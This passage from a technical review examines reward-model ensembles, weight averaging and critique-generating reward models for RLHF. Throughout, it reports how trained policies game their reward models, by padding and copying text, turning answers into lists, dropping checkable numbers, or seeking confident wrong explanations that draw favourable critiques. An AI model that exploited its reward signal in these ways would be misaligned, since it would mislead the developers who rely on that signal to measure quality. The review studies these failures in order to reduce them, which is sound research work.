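Neither Hong and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues included the Generalizable Reward Model among their baselines, so their gains can't be ranked against those from a text-generation loss. The HARVE experiments use that model as one to edit rather than as a baseline. The most direct comparison is by Duan and colleagues, who found that adding the text-generation loss to their sparse representation rarely helped.

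The methods can be compared only indirectly on RM-Bench because their backbones and training data differ. With a Gemma-2B backbone, the text-generation loss slightly lowered accuracy on hard pairs, whereas sum-to-zero regularization raised it for an 8B model and HARVE raised it for seven of eight models. These results still suggest that a developer worried about style should not rely on text-generation regularization alone. HARVE also had a large effect on the 3B Generalizable Reward Model, which shows that a model trained with Yang and colleagues' method can retain weaknesses that changing only the head can reduce.

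## When does averaging several reward models help?

A developer can also train several reward models without changing their design. An ensemble combines the scores of these models, its members, into one reward. If the members make different mistakes, a response that exploits a flaw in one should score poorly with the others. Ensembles reduce overoptimization in most experiments. But averaging can't remove an error that every member makes, and models trained on the same data share many errors.

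### Three ways to combine the scores

In the usual design, k reward models train on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the training data. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the members' rewards r₁, …, r_k. The first is the mean:

m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

The second is the minimum:

R = min(r₁, …, r_k)

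The third subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the mean:

R = m − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − m)²

Suppose three members score two responses, and λ is 0.5.

| Response | Members' rewards | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean favours A because of a single high score, while the other two rules favour B. If that high score is a mistake, a policy trained on the mean can exploit it. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it always uses the lowest score, even when the other scores are right.

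The variance penalty can make exploiting one member counterproductive. If the first member's reward for A rises from 4 to 5, the mean rises to 2.33, but the variance rises from 2 to 3.56, and the combined reward falls from 1.0 to 0.56. In general, raising one member's reward lowers the combined reward once that member's reward exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). The penalty also applies when one member's reward is unusually low, so it can lower the combined reward of good responses. The penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling them all quadruples the variance. Some later studies subtract the standard deviation instead, which only doubles.

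Using the minimum or the variance requires the members' rewards to have a common zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide. If one member scored every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others did, it would always supply the minimum, and the ensemble would act like a single model on that prompt. The offset would not change how the mean ranks the responses, because it would lower all of their means equally. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues address the problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small penalty, 0.01 · (r⁺ + r⁻)², to the loss for each training pair. Hong and colleagues' later sum-to-zero penalty is similar but applies to the average of a whole batch.

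### Ensembles with clean and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using Gao and colleagues' synthetic design. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxy models trained on the same 46,000 prompts.

Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models trained on clean labels avoided overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, whether their scores were combined using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single models. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the gain reached about 75%, but taking the mean led to overoptimization, while the other two rules still avoided it.

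The ensembles worked less well under PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score and penalizing variance across the ensemble both reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score was clearly lower.

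Training on the mean may have failed with noisy labels because the policy moved towards responses that some reward models scored much higher than others did. During PPO, the variance among the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty.

Most of the benefit came from the first four members, and a fifth added little. Ensembles also helped at every reward model size and with different amounts of training data, so a developer can combine them with a larger model or more data.

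These experiments suit ensembles well, because randomly flipped labels give the members no common bias to learn.

### Why pretraining seeds matter more

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to study how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), giving helpful answers in a conversation, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

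On familiar data, the models were almost equally accurate. The 3B models for TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when scoring 64 new summaries, they often gave different ones the top score. Two models had the same top summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and only 26% of the time if they didn't.

The models also differed in how much they overrated the chosen summary. On average, the model that chose it gave it a reward of 2.88, models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. If 2.35 is the fairest estimate, models with the same pretraining overrate the summary by about half as much as the model that chose it.

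The likely reason is that preference pairs provide little information about how to score unfamiliar text, so the scores depend heavily on the features the backbone learned in pretraining. Members that differ only in fine-tuning seed have different initial heads and see the examples in a different order, but they start with the same features and tend to make similar errors on new text. Members with different pretraining seeds start from different random weights and see different samples of the pretraining text, so their features differ more.

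Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this diversity improves results by building ensembles of five reward models that varied either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the response chosen by the 3B models beat an ordinary response from the same policy, as judged by a larger T5 reward model.

| Reward | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
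|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Different pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the gain on TL;DR, from 2.0 points to 4.7. The difference was smaller on helpfulness and was not statistically significant when PaLM 2, a separate language model, judged the responses. The mean did better than the minimum in every comparison here, although the cautious rules had a slight advantage with the smallest models on TL;DR. Yang and colleagues' three-model baseline was the less diverse type of ensemble.

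Under PPO, the advantage of using different pretraining seeds depended on model size. On TL;DR with the weakest KL penalty, the evaluator's average reward for 770M models was 1.43 with a single reward model, 1.56 with the mean of reward models from different fine-tuning seeds, and 2.04 with the mean of those from different pretraining seeds. For 3B models, the figures were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so varying the fine-tuning seed gave nearly the same reward as varying the pretraining seed.

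Policies could overoptimize even against the more diverse ensembles. With an ensemble of 220M-parameter models that differed in pretraining, reducing the KL penalty weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's reward from −0.34 to −0.82. PaLM 2 also detected more overoptimization than the T5 evaluator, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and may have shared some of their errors as a result.

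### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies had learned to write. They used 770M reward models with different pretraining seeds and found several habits that the ensemble did not prevent:

- On the helpfulness task, about half of the answers became lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them.
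- On TL;DR, summaries became twice as long and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. The preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- On the factual-consistency task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

Policies trained on the individual members developed the same habits, so a cautious rule that penalizes disagreement between members would have had little to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

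Shared training data are a plausible source of such errors. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that scalar reward models memorize dataset-specific shortcuts, such as which language model wrote a response. On new pairs, the models also relied too much on simple cues such as length and compliance. The study did not test ensembles, but members trained on the same pairs could easily learn the same shortcuts, even with different random seeds.

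### How correlation limits averaging

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean error:

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding members reduces only the part of the error variance that the members don't share. If the correlation between members' errors is ρ = 0.6, averaging five members leaves 68% of a single model's error variance; if ρ = 0.9, it leaves 92%. No number of members could bring these figures below 60% and 90%. Making the members less alike can therefore help more than adding members. Three members with a correlation of 0.4 leave 60% of the variance, the same as an infinite ensemble with a correlation of 0.6.

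Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent models would reduce the variance as much:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five members with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, and with ρ = 0.9 to about 1.1.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend this analysis to what an ensemble can detect and what best-of-n sampling can exploit. In a simple version of their model, each member's error is the sum of a part c, which all members share, and an independent part u of its own. Then

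error variance of the mean = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

average disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for the same response. The shared part does not appear in the disagreement at all. Take five members with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1. Their disagreement is only 0.08, but the error variance of their mean is 1.02. If the two values are swapped, disagreement rises to 0.8, while the error variance falls to 0.3. An ensemble whose members rarely disagree can therefore be the less reliable one.

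Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone aren't enough to identify the shared error. If every member gives lists two extra points, lists might really be two points better, or every member might overrate them by two. The scores would be the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires either further assumptions about the errors or outside evidence, such as human judgments or answers that a program can check.

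Their result for best-of-n assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If the mean has error variance v, the reward of the chosen response exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v log n)

apart from any offset that applies to every response to the prompt. (For errors that are not normal, v is a somewhat larger quantity than the variance.) With σ² = 1 and n = 32, the limit is 2.63 for a single model, 2.17 for five members with ρ = 0.6, and 1.18 for five independent members. The correlated ensemble has the same limit with 32 responses as the single model has with about 11. Averaging therefore makes a given amount of search safer, but the limit keeps growing with n.

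The result does not apply directly to PPO. When later responses depend on earlier scores, the result holds only if the errors still satisfy the assumption after each step. A policy that learns to exploit the reward may violate that assumption.

### What the 2026 measurements found

Afrin and Shihab measured the correlation among four public reward models built on three different backbones. With a held-out reward model as the reference, the four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. That figure may be too low because the reference also makes errors, and Afrin and Shihab prove that its random errors look exactly like errors shared by all the averaged models. Using two references can correct for this if their errors are independent.

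Another experiment used grade-school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the researchers tested every combination of five reward models. The mean of all five chose a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble also overestimated the quality of its choices by less. But 36.7% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and the ensemble chose a wrong answer on nearly three quarters of those.

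No other rule clearly improved on the mean. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty and a weighted average that accounted for the correlations each reached 10.8%, one more problem out of 120 than the mean. This small test used one task and a generator that answered only 3% of problems correctly, so it can't rule out a useful difference elsewhere.

Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules had an advantage under much heavier optimization, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and with randomly flipped labels. Flipped labels probably cause more errors specific to individual reward models, which the minimum and the variance penalty can detect. A developer who expects mostly shared errors has less reason to choose those rules over the mean.

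### Sharing a backbone

An ensemble of k separate reward models needs k times the memory and computation of a single model for each score. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests two designs that use fewer parameters. If a backbone has M parameters and a head has L, k separate models need k(M + L) parameters. The first design puts k heads on one backbone and needs only M + kL. The second also gives each member its own LoRA adapter with A parameters, for a total of M + kL + kA. The adapters let each member change the hidden states slightly.

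Heads on the same backbone have little room to differ. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the weights of a linear head, so if all the heads train on the same batches with small gradient steps, their weights can move closer together but not further apart. And if the reward is the mean, the extra heads have no effect at scoring time that a single head could not reproduce, since

(w₁ · h + … + w_k · h) / k = w̄ · h

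where w̄ is the average of the heads' weights. Separate heads are useful at that stage only for the minimum or for measuring disagreement.

A reward model with three heads nevertheless worked well in one early experiment. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a policy with PPO against a 1.3B three-head model. The policy overoptimized less than one trained on a single reward and reached about the same gold score as one trained on three separate models. The three-head model was trained for one epoch and the separate models for three, so they differed in training time as well as design.

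Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the designs using three members per ensemble and a 7B Llama backbone. All the ensembles gave higher win rates than a single reward model. LoRA and separate models did best under best-of-n, and LoRA did best under PPO, where three separate models did not fit in memory. On MT-Bench, the policy trained with LoRA members scored 4.35 (±0.12) and the one trained with only separate heads scored 4.20 (±0.10), a difference too small to be conclusive. Averaging the members' rewards worked about as well as subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from the average.

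Training only the LoRA adapters worked poorly because the backbone had not yet learned to predict rewards, so the researchers added an earlier stage that trained the whole model on one dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on another. The final stage used only human preferences, which may explain part of the LoRA members' advantage. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also uses LoRA members, and its training objective penalizes uncertainty in the reward.

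### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and then average their weights instead of their scores. This produces a single model of the original size, so scoring a response takes one pass regardless of how many models were averaged.

For linear heads on the same hidden state, averaging the weights and averaging the scores give exactly the same reward. In a deeper network, the two can differ. For example, if a small network's reward is v · b · x, then the weights v = 1, b = 2 and the weights v = 2, b = 1 both give 2x. Averaging these weights gives v = b = 1.5 and a reward of 2.25x, which is close to the 2x from averaging the scores. But a network with v = −1 and b = −2 also gives 2x, and averaging its weights with those of the first network sets both to zero, so every input gets a reward of zero.

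*WARM* avoids this problem by starting all the models from the same pretrained weights. Models fine-tuned from a common starting point tend to be linearly mode connected, which means that models on the straight line between their weights also perform well. The shared starting point limits how diverse the models can be, because models with different pretraining seeds, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, generally can't be averaged this way.

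Averaging the weights also hides disagreement between the members. In the earlier example, three members gave response A rewards of 4, 1 and 1. A weight-averaged model would return only one number, perhaps close to 2, so a developer could no longer take the minimum, subtract the variance or send disputed responses to a person. This matters less when the members share their main errors, since disagreement would not reveal them anyway.

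In a summarization experiment, Ramé and colleagues found that a policy trained on a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on a single reward model. This shows a large benefit over one model, but it doesn't show whether averaging the weights works better than averaging the scores.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains varied copies of layers inside one model and then merges them. It starts with eight copies of the feed-forward layers in a language model's backbone. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token, and a small network called a router selects which of the other seven also process it. After preference training, the method combines the eight copies into ordinary layers by weighted average. The shared expert has a fixed weight of 0.75, and the method learns the other weights from 1,000 preference pairs.

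Fu and Xue tested this on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, with a 13B gold model trained on the same preference data. Under PPO, merged versions that had used four or six routed experts per token generally reached higher gold scores than four-model ensembles or a weight average of three models. Their gold scores still fell after peaking. When the six-expert version was left unmerged, its gold score generally kept rising, so merging seems to have reduced robustness.

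GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, also compared the policies' answers. The policy trained with the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons with the policy trained on an ensemble's mean, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The policy trained with the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The advantage over a simple ensemble is therefore small and depends on the settings.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret because some baselines did worse than guessing. With a 0.5B Qwen backbone, the ordinary reward model chose the preferred response in 38.6% of harmlessness pairs, and the best merged model reached 50.8%. Merging may help stronger reward models less, and Fu and Xue did not test backbones larger than 1.5 billion parameters.

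## What does writing a critique before the score add?

Ensembles use extra computation to run several models. A single reward model can instead use it to write a critique of the response before scoring it. The reward head then computes the score from the hidden state at the end of the critique, so the score depends on the prompt, the response and the critique.

Research from 2024 and early 2025 established this design. Critiques usually raised the reward model's accuracy, including on unfamiliar data, but the gain depended on their quality. With a weak critic, the model could do worse than with no critique.

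### A hidden arithmetic error

Suppose a user asks what 17 notebooks cost at $3.40 each with a 15% discount. One response calculates 17 × 3.40 = 57.80, subtracts 8.67 and gets 49.13, which is correct. Another calculates 17 × 3.40 = 54.80, subtracts 8.22 and gets 46.58.

An ordinary scalar model can give the second response a low reward only if it works out in a single pass, without writing down partial results, that 17 × 3.40 is not 54.80. Nothing else in the response reveals the error, because 8.22 is 15% of 54.80 and the subtraction is correct. If the two responses end in nearly the same hidden state, a linear head will give them nearly the same reward.

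A critique of the second response might read: "17 × 3 is 51 and 17 × 0.40 is 6.80, so the notebooks cost 57.80 before the discount, not 54.80. The total is wrong." Because the model has written down each partial result, the hidden state at the end of the critique can reflect an explicit verdict, and the reward head only has to learn that "the total is wrong" means a low reward. The reward head could use much the same feature to penalize a bug in a program or an invented quotation, which is a reason to expect critiques to help on unfamiliar text.

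### Critiques from an outside model

In the simplest version, another model writes the critique. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, prompted existing language models to briefly critique each response and appended the critique to the reward model's input. They trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs of chatbot answers. The model that critiqued the training responses also critiqued the test responses.

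They compared six critics and three starting models. Two of the starting models were base models, which have had only pretraining, and the third, Command R, had already trained on a large amount of preference data. The table gives the percentage of all RewardBench pairs that the reward models ranked correctly, calculated from the accuracies on the benchmark's four sections.

| Source of critiques | Llama 2 7B base | Command 35B base | Command R 35B |
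|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 62.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 44.6 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| Command R+ | 61.4 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.1 | 74.7 | 77.2 |

Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised both base models' scores by about 12 points. (The text of the paper gives gains of 16 and 14 points.) Critiques from the small Llama model lowered the 7B base model's score by almost 9 points. Command R did worse with every critic, although GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised its accuracy on the hard chat section from 73.9% to 82.5%.

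The gains come from weak reward models, most of which ranked fewer than 40% of the pairs in the easy chat section correctly, worse than chance. Ye and colleagues found that, with the 35B base model, critiques from Command R+ gave a clear advantage at 5,000 to 50,000 training pairs but almost none at 200,000.

They also estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat 200,000 pairs without critiques. But this comparison counts only the training data. The critique-based model also received GPT-4 Turbo's critique of every test response, which more training pairs could not provide.

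To check whether the reward models were just copying the critic's judgments, Ye and colleagues had the critic, Command R+, score the test responses directly from 0 to 10. It did far worse than the reward models on the reasoning and hard chat sections. Many of its reasoning errors were ties, which counted as wrong, so a finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

Ye and colleagues also scored five of the critics against reference critiques by GPT-4. The small Llama model came last, in line with its effect on accuracy. Mixtral scored highest overall, but its critiques raised the 35B base model's accuracy by only half a point. So a general measure of critique quality does not reliably predict how much a critic will help a reward model.

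### Training on the model's own critiques

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, removed the need for an outside critic when scoring. Their model, CLoud, keeps both heads. Its language-model head writes the critique, and its reward head then scores the response. Training has three stages:

1. A stronger teacher model, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, writes a critique of each chosen and rejected response. The backbone and language-model head learn to reproduce these critiques by supervised fine-tuning.
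2. The fine-tuned model writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these replace the teacher's.
3. A new reward head joins the model, and the whole model trains on the responses with their new critiques.

The loss in the last stage is

L = L_reward + λ L_critique

L_critique = −log π(c⁺|x, y⁺) − log π(c⁻|x, y⁻)

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the model's critiques of the chosen and rejected responses. L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, with each reward now also depending on the critique. Ankner and colleagues include the second term to preserve the model's ability to write critiques and to prevent overfitting to the reward task.

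Because the model wrote these critiques itself, the second term has little effect at first. Averaged over the model's own samples, −log π(c) is lowest when the probabilities stay as they were at the end of the first stage. The term starts to counteract reward training only when that training changes how the model writes. It is a regularizer like the one in the Generalizable Reward Model, except that the model also uses the critiques in scoring.

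The second stage matters because the teacher's critiques are more reliable than the model's own. If the teacher's verdict on an answer is right 95% of the time, a reward head trained on its critiques should let the verdict shift the reward by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. If the model's own verdicts are right only 75% of the time, the shift should be log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. If the response also contains independent evidence worth 2.0 against the model's critique, the head trained on the teacher's critiques would still score the response in line with the critique, even though the evidence should outweigh it.

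The experiments support this reasoning. Training the reward head on the teacher's critiques lowered average RewardBench accuracy by 5.60 points with the 8B backbone and 3.03 with the 70B one. The 8B model trained this way did about a point worse than a plain scalar model, so the teacher's explanations do not automatically improve a reward model.

The second stage may not remove the mismatch completely. The model has just learned to reproduce the teacher's critiques of the responses it now critiques, so its own critiques could be better in training than on new text. The reward head would then still rely on them too much.

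CLoud, using its own critiques, beat plain scalar models trained from the same Llama 3 base models on the same pairs. Its RewardBench accuracy was 4.65 points higher at 8B and 5.84 points higher at 70B, with gains in all four sections. On the chat and safety sections, the 8B model with critiques beat the 70B model without them.

The gains in best-of-n sampling were smaller. Ankner and colleagues drew up to 16 responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct for each of the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a test based on real user requests. The judge compared the selected responses with those of a larger Llama model. With 16 responses to choose from, critiques raised the win rate by 1.84 points for the 8B reward model and 0.89 for the 70B one. The judge was Llama 3.1 405B, which also supplied the training labels and critiques, so some of this gain could reflect closer agreement with that one model. Using the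 405B model's critiques in training would have lowered the win rate by 3.31 and 1.56 points, more than the whole gain.

### Critiques without a stronger teacher

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a developer already has the strongest available model and so has no better one to learn from. Its method, Critic-RM, generates all the critiques with the backbone, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and uses the preference labels to select the useful ones.

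In Critic-RM, the backbone first writes ten critiques of every response, each ending in a score from 1 to 10. Critic-RM keeps a preference pair only if the chosen response has the higher average score. If the chosen response averages 6.5 and the rejected one 7.0, Critic-RM discards the pair and its critiques, because either the critiques or the label must be wrong.

The remaining critiques still vary in quality, so Yu and colleagues tried two ways of refining them. In the summarization version, the backbone reads all ten and writes a combined critique, which should keep recurring points and drop occasional mistakes. In the ranking version, it rates each critique from 1 to 10 and keeps the best two.

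The last step trains both heads, with a loss whose weights change over time:

L = λ L_critique + (1 − λ) L_reward

During the first of two epochs, λ is 1 and the model learns only to write critiques. During the second, λ falls steadily to 0.1, so the reward loss ends with a weight of 0.9. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because language models benefit from training on varied critiques, while reward models tend to overfit after more than one pass over the data. Constant weights and the reverse order both gave lower accuracy.

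They derive the two losses by treating the critique as an unobserved step between the response and the preference label. If q is the model's distribution over critiques and p\* is that of an ideal critic, Jensen's inequality gives

−log P(label) ≤ E_q[−log P(label | critiques)] + KL(q ‖ p\*)

The first term on the right is the reward loss, and the second measures how far the model's critiques are from ideal ones. (The 2024 version of the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) Nobody can sample from an ideal critic, so Yu and colleagues use the filtered critiques instead. They also reverse the direction of the KL divergence, which turns the second term into ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those critiques. After the reversal, the inequality no longer holds in general, so the derivation motivates the training loss but doesn't guarantee anything about it.

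Yu and colleagues tested Critic-RM on RewardBench and on three test sets they treat as out-of-distribution. CrossEval covers skills such as coding and tool use, alone and in combination. QA Feedback contains answers to open-ended questions, and SHP contains Reddit posts ranked by users' votes. All the trained models in the table share a backbone and training pairs, and each score uses one critique. Accuracies are in percent.

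| Model | RewardBench | CrossEval | QA Feedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, prompted as a judge | 84.0 | 71.8 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Scalar model | 86.4 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| CLoud | 87.6 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Critic-RM, summarization | 89.6 | 73.0 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 90.5 | 74.7 | 60.2 | 66.2 |

Critic-RM's headline improvement of 3.7% to 7.3% on RewardBench combines two comparisons. Against the scalar model, the relative gain was 3.7% for summarization (3.2 percentage points) and 4.7% for ranking (4.1 points). Against Llama 3.1 405B as a prompted judge, the gains were 6.2% and 7.3%. More than half of the gain over the scalar model comes from the safety section, where accuracy rose by over 10 points.

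On the three out-of-distribution sets, both versions scored about 2.5 points higher on average than the scalar model. The gains on QA Feedback and SHP were between 1.1 and 2.8 points, and each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point. Critiques helped on every set, but there is no sign that they helped more on unfamiliar data than on RewardBench.

CLoud's advantage was also much smaller here than in the original study. With a 70B backbone, it gained 1.2 points on RewardBench instead of 5.84, and it did slightly worse than the scalar model on SHP. The backbone was newer and already trained to follow instructions, which may have left less room for improvement. Yu and colleagues also had less reason than Ankner and colleagues to tune CLoud well.

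Critic-RM was most useful when labels were scarce. In the 2024 version of the paper, Yu and colleagues report that with a tenth of the data it scored 87.5% to 87.7% on RewardBench, more than the scalar model scored with all the data. The scalar model trained on a tenth of the data scored 81.5%, below the 84.0% that the untrained backbone scored as a judge. A likely explanation is that critiques draw on the backbone's existing ability to judge responses, whereas a new reward head has to learn from the labels alone.

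Some of Critic-RM's gain may come from filtering the training data rather than from writing a critique before each score. Yu and colleagues found that removing the pairs where the backbone disagreed with the label also improved an ordinary reward model. A developer could therefore use critiques once, to clean the training data, and then score responses without them.

### Averaging over several critiques

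A model that samples its critiques can write several for the same response, and each may lead to a different reward. Both CLoud and Critic-RM can average these rewards.

Averaging over multiple critiques helped CLoud very little. Ankner and colleagues tried up to 16 critiques and found an improvement only in RewardBench's reasoning section, where the gain was at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. That section has 1,431 pairs, so the gains amount to about ten and seven pairs. Averaging did not improve the ArenaHard win rate.

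Ankner and colleagues found that, within the reasoning section, the benefit of more critiques depended on the length of the solution. Accuracy improved consistently with more critiques when solutions were one or two sentences long, but for longer solutions it fell beyond eight critiques.

A small model of the process suggests why. Suppose every critique either praises a response or claims to have found an error, and the reward depends only on which. Let q be the chance that a critique finds the error in a wrong solution, and f the chance that it claims an error in a correct one. With one critique per response, and ties broken at random, the correct solution wins with probability

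½ + ½(q − f)

If q is 0.6 and f is 0.2, this is 70%, and averaging over many critiques brings it close to 100%. If the solution is hard to follow, so that q is only 0.1 and f is 0.3, one critique gives 40% and averaging over many gives almost zero, because averaging also removes the cases where a single critique leads to the right judgment by luck. This could explain why accuracy falls on longer solutions, if the 8B model misjudged many of them more often than not, but Ankner and colleagues did not test this.

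Yu and colleagues found somewhat larger gains with 32 critiques. RewardBench accuracy rose by 0.9 points for both CLoud and the summarization version of Critic-RM, and by 0.5 points for the ranking version. The improvement came from the reasoning and safety sections, while the chat sections barely changed. Most of the benefit of critiques therefore comes from the first one.

### When the critique is wrong

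The main objection to this design is that the reward head cannot check a critique independently of the network that wrote it. If the model misses the multiplication error and writes that the total is correct, the critique adds apparent evidence for a wrong answer. A well-written critique can mislead the head as easily as a badly written one, because the head has learned to respond to verdicts.

The ablations show that bad critiques can make reward models worse. Two of Ye and colleagues' three reward models got worse with critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat. Critic-RM did poorly when Yu and colleagues skipped the filter, especially on the hard chat section, where a careless critique is likely to praise the wrong response. However, these experiments change the critiques throughout training. A more direct test would give a trained model a deliberately wrong critique and measure how much the reward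 changes.

A critique can sound sensible and still miss the point, as an example in the 2024 version of Yu and colleagues' paper shows. The prompt asks for a time when the writer had to make a difficult decision, but the rejected response describes fixing a software bug and never mentions a decision. CLoud's critique praises the rejected response as clear, specific and engaging, and faults the chosen response for lacking depth. CLoud then gives the rejected response 0.66 and the chosen one 0.46. The scalar model made the same mistake without a critique, giving the rejected response 0.56 and the chosen one 0.27, so here the critique failed to correct the error but did not cause it.

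Critic-RM ranked this pair correctly, at 0.97 for the chosen response and 0.07 for the rejected one, but part of its reasoning was unsound. Its critique identifies the missing decision. The critique also includes the objection that the rejected response is a fictional account, which is equally true of the chosen one, since a language model has no career to describe.

It seems common for a model to write a flawed critique and still choose the right response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human annotators' critiques on pairs from HelpSteer3. When the model chose the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B reasoning reward model. A critique counted as flawed if it missed the annotators' main points, either because it was false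 or because it dwelt on trivial faults. When the model chose the wrong response, its critique was almost always flawed too.

Flawed reasoning rarely led to the right answer on mathematics problems, which have many possible answers, but a choice between two responses is easy to get right by luck. These results come from generative models that compare two responses, so the percentages may differ for a model that critiques one response and then scores it.

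They still expose a weakness in Critic-RM's filter, which checks only whether the scores agree with the label. A critique that reaches the right score for a bad reason passes. The ranking step is meant to catch these, but it relies on the model to judge its own critiques, and Wang and colleagues found that language models are poor at this without a human critique for comparison. On 49 hand-checked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 36 critiques correctly by itself and 45 when it could compare their main points with a human's. GPT-5 mini classified 24 correctly by itself and 42 with the comparison.

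*EnGRICH* (2026) uses a similar comparison to measure the quality of critiques. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback on a pair of responses into a checklist and matches the critique's claims to it, each claim to at most one item. If M is the total strength of the matches, a the number of claims and h the number of items on the checklist, the score is

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

If a critique makes two claims and each fully matches a different item on a four-item checklist, it scores 0.67. Adding four claims that match nothing lowers the score to 0.40, so a critic cannot raise its score by listing every possible fault.

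Better critiques also seem to produce better verdicts. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two generative reward models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both models chose the right response more often on held-out pairs when they received extra reward for critiques that matched human ones than when they were rewarded only for the verdict. The extra reward requires human critiques, which are expensive to collect.

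It is less clear how reliable critiques remain under optimization. Ankner and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both tested best-of-n sampling with at most 16 responses, a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats. Reinforcement learning could push a policy much further, towards responses, such as confident explanations of wrong answers, that reliably draw favourable critiques. The reward model has limited ability to learn to resist this, because CLoud and Critic-RM both fix the critiques' text before training the reward head on them. The reward loss can teach the head to discount a bad critique but cannot directly teach the model to write a better one. A later method, LatentRM, is designed to address this limitation.

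## Can critiques be trained to improve the score directly?

In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) keep training the critic alongside the reward head and reward each critique for how well it helps a scalar model predict human preferences. Their model, LatentRM, scored higher overall than scalar, generative and hybrid models with the same backbone. But a hybrid whose critic trains on a separate reward came close, so most of the gain does not depend on the new objective.

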